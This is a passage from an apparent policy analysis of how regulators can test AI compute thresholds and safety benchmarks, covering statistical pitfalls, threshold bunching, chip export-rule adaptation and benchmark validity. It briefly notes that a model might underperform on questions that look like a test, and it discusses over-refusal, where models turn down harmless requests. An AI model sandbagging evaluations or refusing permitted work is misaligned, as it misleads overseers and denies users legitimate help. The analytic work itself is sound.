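Chetty and colleagues replied that the placebo test was flawed. Value-added scores come from past test results, so a class that has a lucky year raises its teacher's score as well as its own results. If that teacher then moves up a grade with the same pupils, the luck makes the two correlate even when the scores are unbiased. They simulated data designed so that their method was valid, and it still failed the placebo test. They also removed teachers who had taught the same pupils the year before. In New York, this cut the placebo figure from 0.171 to 0.052, which was no longer statistically different from zero, and did not significantly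 change the main result.

The simulation is strong evidence that a failure with prior test scores can't settle the matter. However, Rothstein also found a smaller failure using only characteristics such as race and eligibility for free school lunches, which include no test results and so aren't affected by this kind of luck. Chetty and colleagues point out that they found no such relation in New York using parents' income and similar facts. They also say Rothstein's way of filling in the missing scores creates its own bias. In schools with no missing data, the scores looked accurate, though Rothstein considers those estimates imprecise.

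The two sides did not reach a consensus, and neither was disinterested, since Chetty and Rothstein had testified on opposite sides of a California lawsuit over teachers' job protections. But the argument narrowed the range of plausible answers. In 2009 Rothstein had thought the main figure could be anywhere from 0.6 to 1. By 2017 his preferred estimate was about 0.85, while Chetty and colleagues' estimate was still 0.96.

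What remained was partly a disagreement about use. Chetty and colleagues argue that the difference between 86% and 96% hardly matters for deciding whether a policy based on the scores would help pupils on average. Rothstein was also concerned with individual teachers, and estimated that even in a best case about a quarter of those with unusual classes or scores could end up in the wrong category. The event-based test can't resolve this, because it measures

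slope = (V + C) ÷ (V + B + 2C),

where *V* is the variance of teachers' true effects, *B* is the variance of the bias from sorting, and *C* is the covariance between the two. Suppose that true effects have a standard deviation of 1, the bias has one of 0.3, and the two correlate at −0.3, perhaps because schools give their hardest classes to their best teachers. Then *C* is −0.09 and the slope is 0.91 ÷ 0.91 = 1. The scores look perfect on average, although about a third of teachers have scores that are wrong by more than 0.3. Chetty and colleagues agree that their design does not measure this kind of bias and recommend separate studies of it.

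A regulator who used a developer's next model as a placebo could run into a problem like the one in Ms. Lee's class. Developers whose current model does well attract investment and train a bigger one next, so later compute would correlate with earlier capability even if the compute count were a sound indicator. The regulator could repeat the test on developers that had committed the money for their next training run before they knew how the current model would perform.

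## Testing with few cases, missing data and developers who adapt

A regulator is unlikely to have accurate figures for as many as 60 of the largest models. By mid-2025 the research group Epoch AI had identified 33 models that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. They came from 12 developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had made 19 of them. Epoch rated only nine of its compute estimates as high-precision.

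### Fifteen models

Suppose compute and harm-test scores correlate at 0.80 among 15 models. A correlation can't exceed 1, so chance can pull a high one down further than it can push it up. A transformation devised by the statistician Ronald Fisher converts the correlation to a scale on which the error is about equal in both directions:

z = ½ × ln((1 + 0.80) ÷ (1 − 0.80)) ≈ 1.10

standard error = 1 ÷ √(15 − 3) ≈ 0.29

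95% interval for z ≈ 1.10 ± 1.96 × 0.29, or 0.53 to 1.66

Converting the two ends back, with r = (e^(2z) − 1) ÷ (e^(2z) + 1), gives a range of 0.49 to 0.93. In the specification for a compute threshold, the expected correlation was 0.7 and anything below 0.5 counted as a failure. An observed correlation of 0.80 therefore doesn't quite rule out failure, and ruling it out with an observed 0.70 would take about 41 models.

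The shortage of cases may ease. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. But many of those models will be closely related.

### Models from the same family

Three models that share a base model and most of their training data may all score unusually high for the same reason. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes the equivalent problem with groups of related test questions. The more strongly the scores in a group are correlated, the fewer independent cases the group counts as, down to one if they always move together. Fifteen models from five families could therefore provide as little evidence as five independent models. The interval around 0.80 would then run from −0.28 to 0.99.

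Models from the same family resemble each other more in some studies than in others. *Hidden Clones* (2026) found that the errors of 17 models that process images and text correlated at 0.67 within families and 0.53 across them. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found no clear family difference when models estimated rough quantities, because all of them tended to make the same mistakes. A mistake common to every model has little effect on a correlation across models because it moves all the scores together, but a mistake confined to one family distorts the correlation more, because three related models can make one accident look like three separate pieces of evidence.

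The usual remedy is to resample families instead of models:

1. Assign each model to a family before calculating any correlation.
2. Draw families at random, putting each one back after drawing it, until there are as many as in the original data. Keep all the members of each family drawn.
3. Calculate the correlation in this new sample.
4. Repeat several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

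The first step stops anyone from choosing the families that give the best answer. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) grouped models into a family if they came from the same organization, shared a series name and numbered at least three. A regulator could adopt the first two conditions and treat a model with no others in its series as a family of one.

The adjustment can be modest. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) compared language models' research proposals in 1,200 pairs, in 200 groups of six pairs. Resampling whole groups widened the intervals by 11% to 27% and left the ranking of the models unchanged. With only five families, however, resampling can produce only 126 different samples, so the interval is unreliable. The regulator should then also drop each family in turn and report how much the correlation changes. If it falls from 0.80 to 0.30 without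 one developer's models, most of the evidence for the correlation comes from those models.

### Everything rises with the year

The compute used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months, according to Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Spending, capability and recorded incidents have risen too. Any two quantities that grow every year will correlate, whether or not they have anything to do with each other. In this invented example, compute predicts nothing among models of the same year:

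| Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Harm scores, in the same order | Correlation within the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10^24, 10^25, 10^26 | 20, 26, 20 | 0 |
| 2025 | 10^25, 10^26, 10^27 | 40, 34, 40 | 0 |
| 2026 | 10^26, 10^27, 10^28 | 60, 66, 60 | 0 |

Across all nine models, the exponent of compute correlates with harm scores at 0.69. *Detrending* removes the part of that correlation due to the date. The simplest version subtracts each year's average from both the exponents and the harm scores, then correlates the remainders. Here the result is zero. Detrending also lets a regulator pool many small groups, such as six models from each half-year, when each group is too small to analyze alone.

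Yearly totals, such as the number of incidents, have only one value per year, so the test is instead whether incidents grew fastest in the years when compute grew fastest. Ten years of data provide only nine year-to-year changes, so the answer will usually be imprecise.

Detrending can discard real evidence. If extra compute made the models of 2026 more dangerous than those of 2024, comparing models only within each year misses that effect. A regulator should publish the correlation with and without detrending. If only the correlation without detrending is high, compute may not help the regulator choose which of this year's models to inspect.

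### Models below the line

If only models above a compute threshold get expert tests, the tested models have a narrower range of compute than models in general. This weakens the correlation:

correlation among tested models = u × r ÷ √(1 − r² + u² × r²)

Here *r* is the correlation among all models, and *u* is the spread of compute among tested models divided by its spread among all models. With *r* = 0.70 and *u* = 0.5, the tested models would show a correlation of only 0.44, and a sound threshold would fail its specification. The formula can also be used to estimate *r* from the correlation among tested models, but only if the same linear relation holds above and below the threshold. Checking that requires testing models below the threshold.

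Testing a random sample of models below the threshold checks this directly and also reveals dangerous models that the threshold misses. Suppose 30 dangerous models fall above the threshold and 1,000 models fall below it, and the regulator tests 60 of the 1,000 at random. Finding one dangerous model among the 60 would suggest that there are about 17 among the 1,000, in which case the threshold misses more than a third of all dangerous models.

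Finding dangerous models in a small random sample can show that the threshold is badly placed, but finding none is much weaker evidence that it is well placed. Even with 48 dangerous models below the threshold, a sample of 60 would miss all of them about one time in 20. A sample that small can't show that the threshold misses no more than one dangerous model in 10, because the regulator would have to rule out more than three misses, which means testing over half of the 1,000.

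Cheap automated tests make the search more efficient. The regulator could run them on all 1,000 models, then give expert tests to the 100 highest scorers and to a random 50 of the other 900. Each dangerous model found among those 50 would stand for 18 dangerous models among the 900 (900 ÷ 50 = 18). The random 50 matter because the automated tests may also miss some dangerous models.

### Compute figures that nobody has published

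Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reports that developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive models. Outsiders have to estimate compute without these figures. Where Epoch lacked training details, it often estimated compute from benchmark scores. When it tried this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

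That is a reasonable way to guess a missing number, but a poor basis for testing whether compute tracks capability, because the estimates already assume that it does. Epoch also looked for large models from lesser-known developers by searching for high benchmark scores, so its list could omit a model that used a lot of compute but performed badly. A regulator should leave imputed figures out of the main analysis. With the nine high-precision estimates alone, a correlation of 0.80 would have an interval from 0.29 to 0.96.

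Dropping models with undisclosed compute could bias the test, since developers that publish their compute may differ from those that don't. The regulator can instead give each undisclosed figure a plausible range, then find the lowest and highest correlations those ranges allow. If even the lowest correlation passes the test, no values within those ranges would change the result.

Disclosed figures may be wrong too. Ansari notes that compute rules in the EU, and formerly in the US, have relied on developers' own reports, with no independent technical means of checking them. The Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* describes two ways to estimate compute, one based on hardware and the other on a model's parameters. Comparing the two estimates would catch some mistakes. To catch deliberate misreporting, a regulator would need records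 that the developer doesn't control, such as a cloud provider's bills. But one provider's records won't cover work done elsewhere or on the developer's own machines.

### Incidents or reports of incidents

Incident counts are only indirect evidence of harm because they depend on both how many incidents happen and what share of them somebody reports. The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to ComplexDiscovery's report on Stanford's 2026 AI Index. If the share reported had risen from 20% to 31%, the true number would have stayed at about 1,170. The total also depends heavily on who is counting and how. A separate monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, listed 435 reports in January 2026 alone.

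The number of reports probably also rises with a product's popularity. A chatbot with 500 million users will generate more complaints and news stories than an equally risky one with 5 million. Dividing the number of reports by the number of users helps, though journalists may still pay more attention to famous products.

Reports of trivial errors can serve as a negative control. If they grew as fast as reports of serious injuries, the likely explanation would be greater reporting effort. Counts of deaths and large financial losses depend less on reporting effort because someone usually records these events anyway, but there may be too few to analyze. A new legal duty to report will produce a jump on the day it starts, so analysts should not compare counts from before and after that date.

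### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Even a perfect dataset describes the past, and using an indicator can change what it measures. The economist Charles Goodhart warned in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that a statistical pattern tends to "collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by people who want to use it for control. The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in a 1970s paper on evaluating social programs that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the process it was meant to monitor. In one of his examples, contractors in Texarkana who were paid for raising pupils' test scores taught the pupils the answers to the test.

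Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, only one of which involves anyone gaming the rule:

- *Regressional*: choosing cases with high scores also chooses cases with lucky errors. If an indicator's reliability is 0.8, models that score two standard deviations above average will on average be only 1.6 above it in what the indicator reliably measures.
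- *Extremal*: a relation found in the ordinary range may not hold at the extremes. Data on models trained with 10^24 FLOP may be a poor guide to those trained with 10^28.
- *Causal*: the regulator's own intervention breaks the link. If compute and dangerous capability go together partly because rich developers also hire the best researchers, limiting their chips leaves the researchers in place.
- *Adversarial*: people with other goals respond to the rule. Campbell's law belongs here.

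Drift can also weaken a threshold without anyone gaming it. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) describes how a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might perform like one trained with 10^27 if its developer used 10,000 times as much compute to run it. Developers have commercial reasons to do this whatever the law requires, so a powerful model below the threshold doesn't prove that its developer was trying to evade the law.

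### A pile just under the line

If nobody responds to a threshold, about as many cases should fall just below it as just above. An excess of cases just below, followed by a gap, is called *bunching* and can be a sign of adversarial behavior.

Economists have two main tests for manipulation around a threshold, according to the review *Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2021). Justin McCrary's 2008 test fits a smooth curve to the number of cases on each side of the threshold and checks whether the curves meet there. In an example from *The State of Applied Econometrics* (2016), the gap between the curves was 0.10 with a standard error of 0.08, which is little evidence of manipulation. The second test compares the number of cases just below the threshold with the number just above it. Suppose 10 models fall between 0.8 × 10^25 and 10^25 FLOP and two fall between 10^25 and 1.25 × 10^25. If each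 model were equally likely to fall on either side, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 4% of the time.

The regulator should decide in advance how wide a window around the line to examine. A wide window may pick up the ordinary decline in the number of models as size increases, and a narrow one may contain almost no models.

Under French employment law, companies with 50 or more employees have extra duties, such as setting up a works council, and far more companies declare 49 employees than 50. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, interpreted this gap as a sign that companies stayed small to avoid these duties. They estimated the resulting losses at less than 1% of GDP if wages were flexible and more than 5% if wages could not fall.

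Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, rebuilt the headcounts from payroll records, and the cluster of companies just below 50 employees disappeared. Companies had mostly kept hiring and reported fewer employees than they had. The share that under-reported rose from about 50% to 70% at the threshold. Companies one or two employees over tended to leave out exactly that many, which careless bookkeeping would not explain. Under-reporting also seemed to help companies avoid setting up a works council. The share with a council jumped from about 25% to 60% once companies declared 50 employees, but hardly changed when they actually had 50.

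The bunching test correctly showed that companies were responding to the rule, but it took a second, independent measure to show whether they were changing their size or only their paperwork. The two responses call for different remedies.

### What developers and chipmakers have done

The clearest AI example comes from hardware. In October 2022 the US restricted exports of advanced chips to China, and one of its limits was a data transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second. The next month Nvidia began legally selling the A800, a version of its A100 chip with the rate cut from 600 to 400, according to Data Center Dynamics. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains that US officials thought such chips could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones.

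In October 2023 the government dropped the transfer rate and added a limit on performance per square millimeter of chip. Rhodium Group's *All In US Places a Big Bet with October 17 Controls* (2023) points out that this limit was 5.92, just under the A100's 6.04. The new rules also created a separate category for chips slightly below the main limits, which reduced the benefit of designing chips to fall just under them.

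Comparable evidence about training runs is lacking. Epoch's list can't supply it, because its estimates are off by an average factor of 2.2, so a cluster of models just below 10^25 FLOP would appear spread across both sides of the threshold. The counts are also fragile. For example, Inflection-2.5's developer said the model used 40% as much compute as GPT-4, which implied 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, but Epoch listed it at 10^25 because it outperformed an earlier model trained with that much. Developers may also have less reason to adapt than Nvidia did, since the export rule threatened sales, while the AI Act's threshold adds duties. Only audited compute figures could settle whether developers adapt.

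### Learning from a handful of cases

A single dangerous model below a threshold refutes the claim that the threshold catches every dangerous model, and capable models below compute thresholds already exist. Investigators can ask why the threshold missed each one. If the model learned from a larger model's output, the rule might need to count the larger model's compute too. If it relied on specialized biology data, a separate rule for that data might work better. Comparing the model with a similar but harmless one helps rule out explanations that apply to both. These cases can't show how often a threshold misses dangerous models, because which cases are found depends on where people look.

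Expert judgment can fill some gaps. Each expert estimates a model's danger as a range before seeing its compute or anyone else's answer. The regulator also includes questions whose answers it already knows. An expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth only half the time is overconfident, and their estimates should carry less weight. Experts who have read the same few papers may share the same errors, as models from one family may.

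Controlled comparisons give the best evidence about causes. A laboratory could train four versions of a small model, varying only the compute and whether the training data includes advanced biology. The harm scores might be:

| | Without biology data | With biology data |
|---|---|---|
| Low compute | 10 | 25 |
| High compute | 15 | 45 |

Extra compute adds 5 points without the biology data and 20 points with it. A threshold between the two compute levels would flag the high-compute version without the data, which scores 15, and pass the low-compute version with the data, which scores 25. Because one team trained all four versions at about the same time, budget, staff and release date can't explain the differences. The team would need to train each version several times to see how much scores vary by chance, and the results would be misleading if a model performed below its ability on questions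 that looked like a test.

Few laboratories can afford such an experiment at 10^25 FLOP, and a result at 10^22 may not hold for models trained with a thousand times more compute. Repeating the experiment at 10^21, 10^22 and 10^23 would at least show whether the effect of the biology data grows or shrinks as compute increases.

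## What such tests found in AI capability and safety benchmarks

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers can run the same benchmark on dozens of models, which gives them far more cases than are available for testing a compute threshold. Article 51 of the AI Act includes benchmarks among the tools for judging whether a model has high-impact capabilities, and developers cite their scores when they describe the risks of a new model. If a benchmark labeled "bias" measures something else, every assessment that relies on it will also measure the wrong thing.

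### Fifty-six benchmarks, fifty-three models

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, the broadest comparison so far, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 56 benchmarks on 53 language models from 31 families. They grouped the benchmarks by stated aim under four capability labels, such as reasoning and knowledge, and seven safety labels, such as bias, privacy and refusal of harmful requests. If the labels describe real properties, two benchmarks with the same label should rank the models in a similar order, and two with different labels should agree less. The test follows the logic of the multitrait-multimethod matrix, although the benchmarks were not designed to fill one.

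Eight benchmarks were excluded first. On four, the best models scored barely higher than the middling ones. On the other four, the rankings disagreed with those from an earlier large study, apparently because models lost marks for the form of their answers. On one of these, bAbI, models were instructed to reply in a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 questions asked for a two-step route such as "west north", and 47 models got all 52 wrong.

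Among the remaining 48, benchmarks with the same label mostly agreed if they measured capability but often didn't if they measured safety. The average correlation within a label was 0.29 higher for capability than for safety. Many pairs of bias benchmarks and many pairs of refusal benchmarks had correlations that were near zero or negative. A regulator who asked developers for "a bias score" would get a different ranking of models depending on which benchmark the developers picked.

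The capability labels had the opposite problem. Reasoning benchmarks correlated about as strongly with knowledge benchmarks as with each other. Excluding summarization, the average correlation between benchmarks was the same to two decimal places whether or not they shared a label, so these benchmarks have convergent validity but lack discriminant validity.

The researchers found a similar pattern in individual answers. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted two item response models, one with a single trait behind both benchmarks and one with a separate trait for each. They then used *AUC* to compare how well the models predicted answers held back from the fitting. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Separate traits raised the AUC by only 0.011 for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark,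 but by 0.032 for two benchmarks with the same safety label.

One pair of safety labels, refusal and over-refusal, did separate. *Over-refusal* benchmarks test whether a model turns down harmless requests, such as a question about killing garden weeds. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to do worse on these benchmarks, with an average correlation of −0.42. Treating the two as separate traits raised the AUC by 0.062, more than for any other pair of labels. Part of that gain may come from the method, because a one-trait model in which both scores must rise together can't describe scores that move in opposite directions. Still, a correlation of −0.42 means that one ranking accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in the other. A regulator therefore needs both rankings, especially since a model that refuses everything gets full marks for refusal.

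### The effect of format

Several bias benchmarks give separate scores for race and gender. If these scores measured racial bias and gender bias, a model's gender score on one benchmark should agree best with its gender score on another. Desai and colleagues instead found that scores for different groups on the same benchmark correlated more closely than scores for the same group on different benchmarks, with correlations 0.72 higher on average. Campbell and Fiske's running-wheel measurements similarly failed to separate hunger from thirst.

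The researchers also tested whether a shared label or a shared format better predicted the correlation between two benchmarks, using all the benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal. The formats were multiple choice, written answers matched against a key, and written answers graded by another language model. Format was the stronger predictor, with a coefficient of 0.275 against 0.138 for label. When the researchers grouped the formats into just two, graded by a language model or not, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the coefficient for label fell to −0.058.

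The second result is weaker than it looks because the comparison barely separates a benchmark's format from its topic. Every benchmark graded by a language model is a refusal benchmark, and only one refusal benchmark uses another format, multiple choice. That benchmark provides some evidence about the effect of format, since its ranking of models was closer to those of other multiple-choice benchmarks than to those of the other refusal benchmarks. Posing the same refusal questions in both formats would isolate that effect more clearly.

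### A bias benchmark that rewards reasoning

BBQ is a popular set of questions about social stereotypes. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly.

Desai and colleagues tested whether BBQ-accuracy, the share of right answers, belongs with the bias benchmarks. Its average absolute correlation with reasoning benchmarks was 0.15 higher than with other bias benchmarks (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). To check the method, they ran the same test on OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark, which correlated much more strongly with benchmarks sharing its label than with those under any capability label they tried.

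The way BBQ is scored may explain part of its result. BBQ-accuracy counts right answers, as reasoning benchmarks do, while several of the other bias benchmarks compare how a model treats different groups. Whatever the cause, a model could look less biased to a regulator merely by reasoning better. OpenAI used BBQ-accuracy as its only bias benchmark when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Anthropic did the same for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026.

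The main findings don't depend on old models. When the researchers split the sample at October 2024, eight of their nine main results held in both halves, and the ninth kept its direction but lost precision. The researchers caution that weak agreement among safety benchmarks may reflect vague labels, or properties that have several parts, rather than bad questions. They did not control for general capability.

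### The general capability factor

A *general capability factor* is the single dimension that explains most differences between AI models across many benchmarks. Models with more training tend to do better at almost everything, so scores for quite different skills rise together. This can hide real distinctions. Suppose that two reasoning benchmarks correlate at 0.60 with each other, and that each also correlates at 0.60 with a knowledge benchmark. The labels look inseparable. But suppose the reasoning benchmarks correlate at 0.70 with the general factor and the knowledge benchmark at 0.90. With the factor held fixed, the partial correlation between the two reasoning benchmarks is

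(0.60 − 0.70 × 0.70) ÷ (1 − 0.70²) ≈ 0.22,

and between reasoning and knowledge it is

(0.60 − 0.70 × 0.90) ÷ √((1 − 0.70²) × (1 − 0.90²)) ≈ −0.10.

Desai and colleagues suggest making this kind of adjustment in future work.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, had already compared safety benchmarks with such a factor. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and put every benchmark on a common scale. Principal component analysis then gave them the weighted sum of scores that varied most from model to model, which they called the capabilities score. This one number captured 70.8% of the variation among the chat models. Among 27 base models, which lack the extra training that makes a chatbot, it captured 78.3%. They then correlated the chat models' rankings on this score with their rankings on safety benchmarks, scored so that higher always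 meant safer:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities score |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Everyday moral knowledge | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| BBQ, disambiguated questions | Stereotypes, when the passage gives the answer | 0.77 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Stereotypes, when it doesn't | −0.37 |
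| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.675 on average, so the top four rows correlate with general capability at least as strongly as one capability benchmark usually does with another. Around half of the safety benchmarks had high correlations. The paper's title is its term for presenting ordinary capability gains as safety progress. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures are out of date, but the two BBQ rows help explain the later finding. Desai and colleagues' BBQ-accuracy averages both kinds of question, and a model can do well on the disambiguated kind by reading carefully.

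Sometimes the designer can remove general capability with arithmetic. *Calibration* is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, and a common measure of it is the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome. Lower is better. Consider three models that each state the same confidence every time:

- Model A is right 90% of the time and says 90%. Its score is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09.
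- Model B is right 60% of the time and says 60%. Its score is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24.
- Model C is right 90% of the time and says 99%. Its score is 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.99² ≈ 0.10.

Model B is perfectly calibrated and C is overconfident, yet C gets a much better score because it answers more questions correctly. Across chat models in Ren and colleagues' data, accuracy had a correlation of 0.955 with the Brier score and 0.20 with a measure that uses only the gap between confidence and accuracy.

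### Whether a high correlation is a fault

Ren and colleagues wanted to guide research, and they argue that safety researchers should work on something else if a safety property improves by itself as models grow. But a regulator usually wants to know whether a particular model is safe enough, and for that purpose it may not matter why the model avoids misconceptions. A strong correlation is also not a flaw in a benchmark when the underlying properties are related. Knowledge useful for weapons should rise with general knowledge, so a sound measure would give roughly the −0.88 found for WMDP.

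The researchers accept much of this. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a blog post about the paper, exempts "diagnostic" benchmarks, which check whether a model has reached some level of capability. Their criticism concerns benchmarks whose scores researchers try to raise.

A commenter on the post, shash42, objected that the correlations may reflect the history of AI more than the benchmarks themselves. Newer models are more capable and have probably had more safety training, so the two would rise together even if neither affected the other. If developers started removing weapons knowledge from their best models, the correlation for WMDP would change even though its questions had not. Someone could also deliberately lower a correlation by choosing models with unusual safety training. adamk, replying for the team, agreed that the correlations are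 not causal and depend on the choice of models, and suggested calculating them among models trained in similar ways.

In Desai and colleagues' data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of 1,000 WMDP questions, and the scoring counted each refusal as a wrong answer. Under this scoring, a capable model that declines to answer gets the same score as a weak one that doesn't know the answers. That would badly mislead a regulator trying to measure what the model could do with its safeguards off.

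A low correlation with general capability does not by itself make a safety benchmark good either, because scores from coin tosses would be unrelated to both capability and safety.

### Is the factor just size?

In the Oxford master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) argues that the general factor is mostly a stand-in for model size. Kearns analyzed the scores of 4,395 models on 19 kinds of puzzle. Scores on different kinds of puzzle correlated at 0.64 on average, or 0.48 after controlling for the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model). A standard factor model found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation that the factors explained. In Kearns's preferred model, which includes size as a variable, no factor dominated, and the three largest accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%.

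The thesis's own comparisons weaken that argument. The preferred model also replaced the straight-line relation between ability and score with an S-shaped curve. A version with the curve but without size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the curve rather than size seems to have broken up the dominant factor. Size also explained less than half of the variation in that factor. Kearns's method predicted scores on unseen puzzles with a lower average error than the main alternative, but the difference was well within what chance could produce (p = 0.64).

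Model size evidently accounts for much of general capability, but not all of it. Training compute may account for more. Among Ren and colleagues' base models, compute and the capabilities score correlated at 0.965. A regulator who validated a compute threshold against general benchmarks would therefore find strong agreement but learn very little about harm.

### How benchmark designers check their work

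Most benchmark designers do not run such tests themselves. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) gave any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to. About a third (35.2%) compared their benchmark with others that measure similar things, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

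Of the definitions that designers gave, 47.8% were contested. This probably explains some of the disagreement among safety benchmarks, since two designers may mean different things by "harmlessness". Choosing questions for convenience also causes problems. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics contest that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that are easy to handle, so a model's score doesn't predict how well it will do with large ones.

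The percentages are approximate, because when two experts coded the same paper, their agreement averaged only 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. The review also omits tests that companies haven't published at a conference.

*How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found further gaps. Of these benchmarks, 81% test only for risks the designers already knew about, 68% use a single exchange with the model, and 79% rely mainly on a pass or failure rate. Only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harms.

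A failure rate is a poor measure of harm without knowing how often people make each kind of request. Suppose half of a benchmark's questions are about running scams and half are about making explosives. Model A fails on 20% of the scam questions, Model B fails on 20% of the explosives questions, and neither fails on any others. Both have a failure rate of 10%. If users ask about scams ten times as often, A will give ten times as many harmful answers, though each of B's may be far more dangerous. Yu and colleagues recommend weighting failures by real-world frequency and severity, and they make rough calculations of this kind.

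### Equal scores, unequal work

Scores can also fail to predict how well a model does longer work. Suppose two models each answer 90% of the short questions in an index correctly. Both then get a job with 20 steps, each as hard as one of the questions, and every step has to be right. The first model never corrects its mistakes, so it completes the job 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12% of the time. The second corrects half of its mistakes as it goes, so it gets 95% of the steps right and completes the job 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% of the time.

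If tiers were based on the index, both models would be in the same one, although the second would be about three times as likely to complete a long task, including a harmful one.

### What a regulator can do with the scores

A regulator should name the exact benchmark and scoring rule, because tests with the same label, such as "bias" or "refusal", can rank models differently. It should ask for results in at least two formats, count refusals separately from wrong answers, and recalculate the correlation between the benchmark's scores and general capability for each new generation of models.

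The implications of a high correlation with general capability depend on the decision. Suppose a model scores 80 on a truthfulness benchmark, models of similar general capability average 82, and a rule requires 75. The developer can't use the score to claim that its safety work made the model unusually truthful. But the model still passes, provided the benchmark measures truthfulness well enough for the rule. Rejecting the score because it correlates with capability would confuse whether the safety work made the model unusually truthful with whether the model is truthful enough to pass.

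A regulator needs many models to show that a safety benchmark adds something beyond general capability. The smallest partial correlation that Wang and colleagues' test can reliably detect would fall from about 0.62 with 20 models to about 0.38 with 53 unrelated ones. Many models are related, so the real limit is higher. A null result from such a sample doesn't prove that the benchmark is redundant.

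A close correlation between two dangerous capabilities also does not justify testing only one of them. The first developer to add a large collection of virology papers to its training data could raise its model's biology score without raising its cyberattack score. A regulator who had dropped the biology test would miss the increase.

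## Checking compute thresholds

### The lines in force

The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is meant to identify models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. California's 2025 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets a threshold ten times higher. It covers any developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Covered developers with yearly revenue above $500 million count as large and must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. According to a 2025 California Assembly committee analysis, developers of any size above the compute threshold must report serious incidents within 15 days, and legislators raised the revenue figure to address opponents' concerns.

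SB 53 targets catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The compute threshold is a proxy for a model's ability to contribute to such harm, while the revenue threshold sorts companies by how easily they can afford compliance. Legislators knew that these thresholds could miss some risks. One of the law's findings, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), is that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future.

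SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026). New York's RAISE Act has used the same compute and revenue figures as SB 53 since it was amended in 2026. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that all three laws concentrate on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* adds that SB 53 and RAISE place duties only on developers, whereas SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, would also have covered the companies that supply computing power. California and New York therefore depend on developers to count their own operations and have no supplier records to check the count against.

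### The case for counting operations

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler (2024) set out the case for compute in *Training Compute Thresholds*. One advantage is that a developer can work out the figure before training starts. For most language models,

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where tokens are the short pieces of text that a model learns from. A developer that plans to train 400 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens will use about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, so it knows months ahead that the model will cross the EU's line. Nobody can run a capability test on a model that doesn't exist yet.

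Counting compute also requires few resources, while a supervised trial of whether a model helps novices plan an attack needs experts, volunteers and secure premises. In principle, outsiders can check the figure from the number of chips a developer used and how long it used them.

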